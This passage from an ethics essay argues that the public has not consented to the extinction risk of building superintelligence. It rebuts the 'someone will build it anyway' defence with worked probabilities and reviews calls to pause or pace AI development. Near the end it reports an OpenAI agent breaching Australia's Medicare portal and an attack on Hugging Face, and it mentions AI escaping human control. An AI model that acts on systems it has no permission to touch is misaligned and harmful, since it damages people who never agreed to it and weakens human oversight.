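Häggström's more basic objection is that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent", an omission he thinks shows a shockingly elitist attitude. He considers it reasonable to ask for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

His 2025 paper explains why he doesn't require everyone to agree. It begins with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is starting to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström accepts Hansson's objection to giving everyone a veto, however. He therefore concludes that informed consent in the medical sense is unsuitable here and that AI companies need collective consent with democratic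 legitimacy. That would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood it.

A majority can agree to a risk without every person consenting to it. If 70% of the world voted to launch, the other 2.4 billion people would be exposed to the risk against their will. Someone who believes in a strict right against risk will say that no vote can take that right away, just as the other passengers can't outvote you and jump the bridge with you in the car. The majority standard makes more sense as a fair procedure for a decision that must be the same for everyone, since it gives each person an equal say.

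The old woman might object that a ban also decides her fate without her consent. If a majority of healthy young people vote against superintelligence, she will die of something it could have cured. Her complaint is serious, and voters should hear it. But the people who vote no are refusing to let somebody else put their lives at risk to try to save her. They aren't taking anything that was hers, and it would be strange if they needed her permission to refuse.

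Bostrom has replied to a related criticism of the surgery comparison. He says that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help her without settling who should decide. He is right, since a doctor can tell a patient her odds of survival without forcing her to have the operation. But the comparison then supports asking people first, because a surgeon who operated on a competent patient without asking her would lose his licence, even if he had calculated that she would probably benefit.

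Consent would also need a limit. Häggström describes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea of a *Faust parameter*, the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson set his own at 2%. If each new system carried a separate 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or 49%. People who had agreed to a single 2% risk wouldn't have agreed to that, so they would need to know whether they were voting on one system or on all the systems the industry would release.

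### Someone else will build it anyway

Company leaders can hardly say they didn't know about the danger. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25% in 2023, and that he and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a public statement that year about the risk of extinction from AI. One explanation Häggström considers is that they continue because they believe somebody else will build the same thing if they stop. Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible".

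The argument that someone will build superintelligence anyway treats a series of human decisions as if it were an approaching asteroid. Each company counts its rivals' plans as background risk and concludes that its own project adds little, and its rivals reason the same way about it. If five companies all rely on this argument, they may end humanity together while each correctly says that the other four would have done so without it. Unlike a prediction of an asteroid's course, the prediction that someone will build superintelligence comes true partly because the people who believe it start building.

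Even if the prediction is correct, a company that stops can still lower the risk. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing extinction. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6%. If one company drops out, the chance falls to 7.8%, which saves nearly 150 million lives on average.

The companies have a better reply if whoever finishes first will control what happens next. Suppose a careful company has a 20% chance of winning the race, and the chance of disaster is 8% if it wins and 12% if any of its rivals does. The overall risk is then 11.2% if the careful company competes and 12% if it doesn't, so it may claim to be protecting us by competing.

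But an extra competitor may make the others hurry. If the careful company's presence adds one percentage point to every company's risk, including its own, the total becomes 12.2%, and the world would be safer without it. The industry's history gives some reason to worry about this. Häggström, drawing on an account by Connor Leahy and others, describes how distrust of DeepMind helped to inspire OpenAI, and how distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Four companies ended up racing, though each founder could believe that his own company made the race safer.

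A favourable total also wouldn't settle the matter for anyone who thinks that people have duties about their own actions. A burglar can't defend himself by proving that another gang planned to rob the same house, and most opponents of consequentialism would refuse the mafia's demand for a similar reason.

Insiders disagree about how free AI companies are to stop. Russell believes that the chief executives all want to disarm but can't do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them, according to Bove. Irving thinks that companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination and that they could simply stop, SMARTmania reports. Axios reported in August 2026 that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause was short, but it shows that the company has some control over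 development, unlike a natural process.

If Russell is right, the argument excuses the executives only by moving responsibility to governments, which can stop all the companies in a country at once and negotiate with other countries. The scale of AI development makes this easier. Bove cites a forecast that US spending on AI infrastructure would pass $600 billion in 2026, and few organisations can afford to compete on that scale or hide the buildings it requires.

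Bostrom lists many ways a pause could still backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, making later progress more sudden and dangerous, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He is less worried about a leading company using its head start to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, although that head start is now only months long. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and they concern a choice that people can make about AI development but not about an earthquake.

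### What the public has agreed to

No government or company has asked the world's population whether it accepts the risk. Campaigners have come closest to proposing that someone should. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In a Handelsblatt interview, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell described an appeal with the same two conditions, that scientists should find the method of making AI safe convincing and that the public should broadly accept it. He would make companies prove that their systems are safe and useful, though he admits that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane.

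The second condition resembles Häggström's standard, but the Statement doesn't specify how to measure public support or how much would be enough. Signatures on such a statement are good evidence that the signers object to the risk, but they aren't evidence of whether other people accept it.

Later appeals have focused on the speed of AI development. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Irving considers the call for a slower pace inadequate.

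Outside evaluators could tell people how dangerous a system is, and nobody can give informed consent without that information. But the evaluators can't consent on the public's behalf, and none of Amodei's three steps lets the public decide. Even if slowing the race makes the risk smaller, it still exposes people to a risk they haven't accepted.

AI development has already harmed some people. In September 2026 SBS News reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an online portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese ("OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals"). Nearly everyone who lives in Australia relies on Medicare, including people who have never used an AI product. They had no practical way to avoid the breach, and neither they nor Hugging Face had agreed to let an American company's agents act on their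 systems. The harm was tiny compared with extinction, but the people affected are alive to demand an explanation and perhaps compensation.

The experts Saeri and colleagues asked also thought that users and the general public were the most exposed to the risks of AI, and that developers and governments were the most responsible for dealing with them. Users who dislike the risk can close their accounts, but that wouldn't have protected anyone's Medicare portal, and it won't protect anyone from a system that escapes human control.
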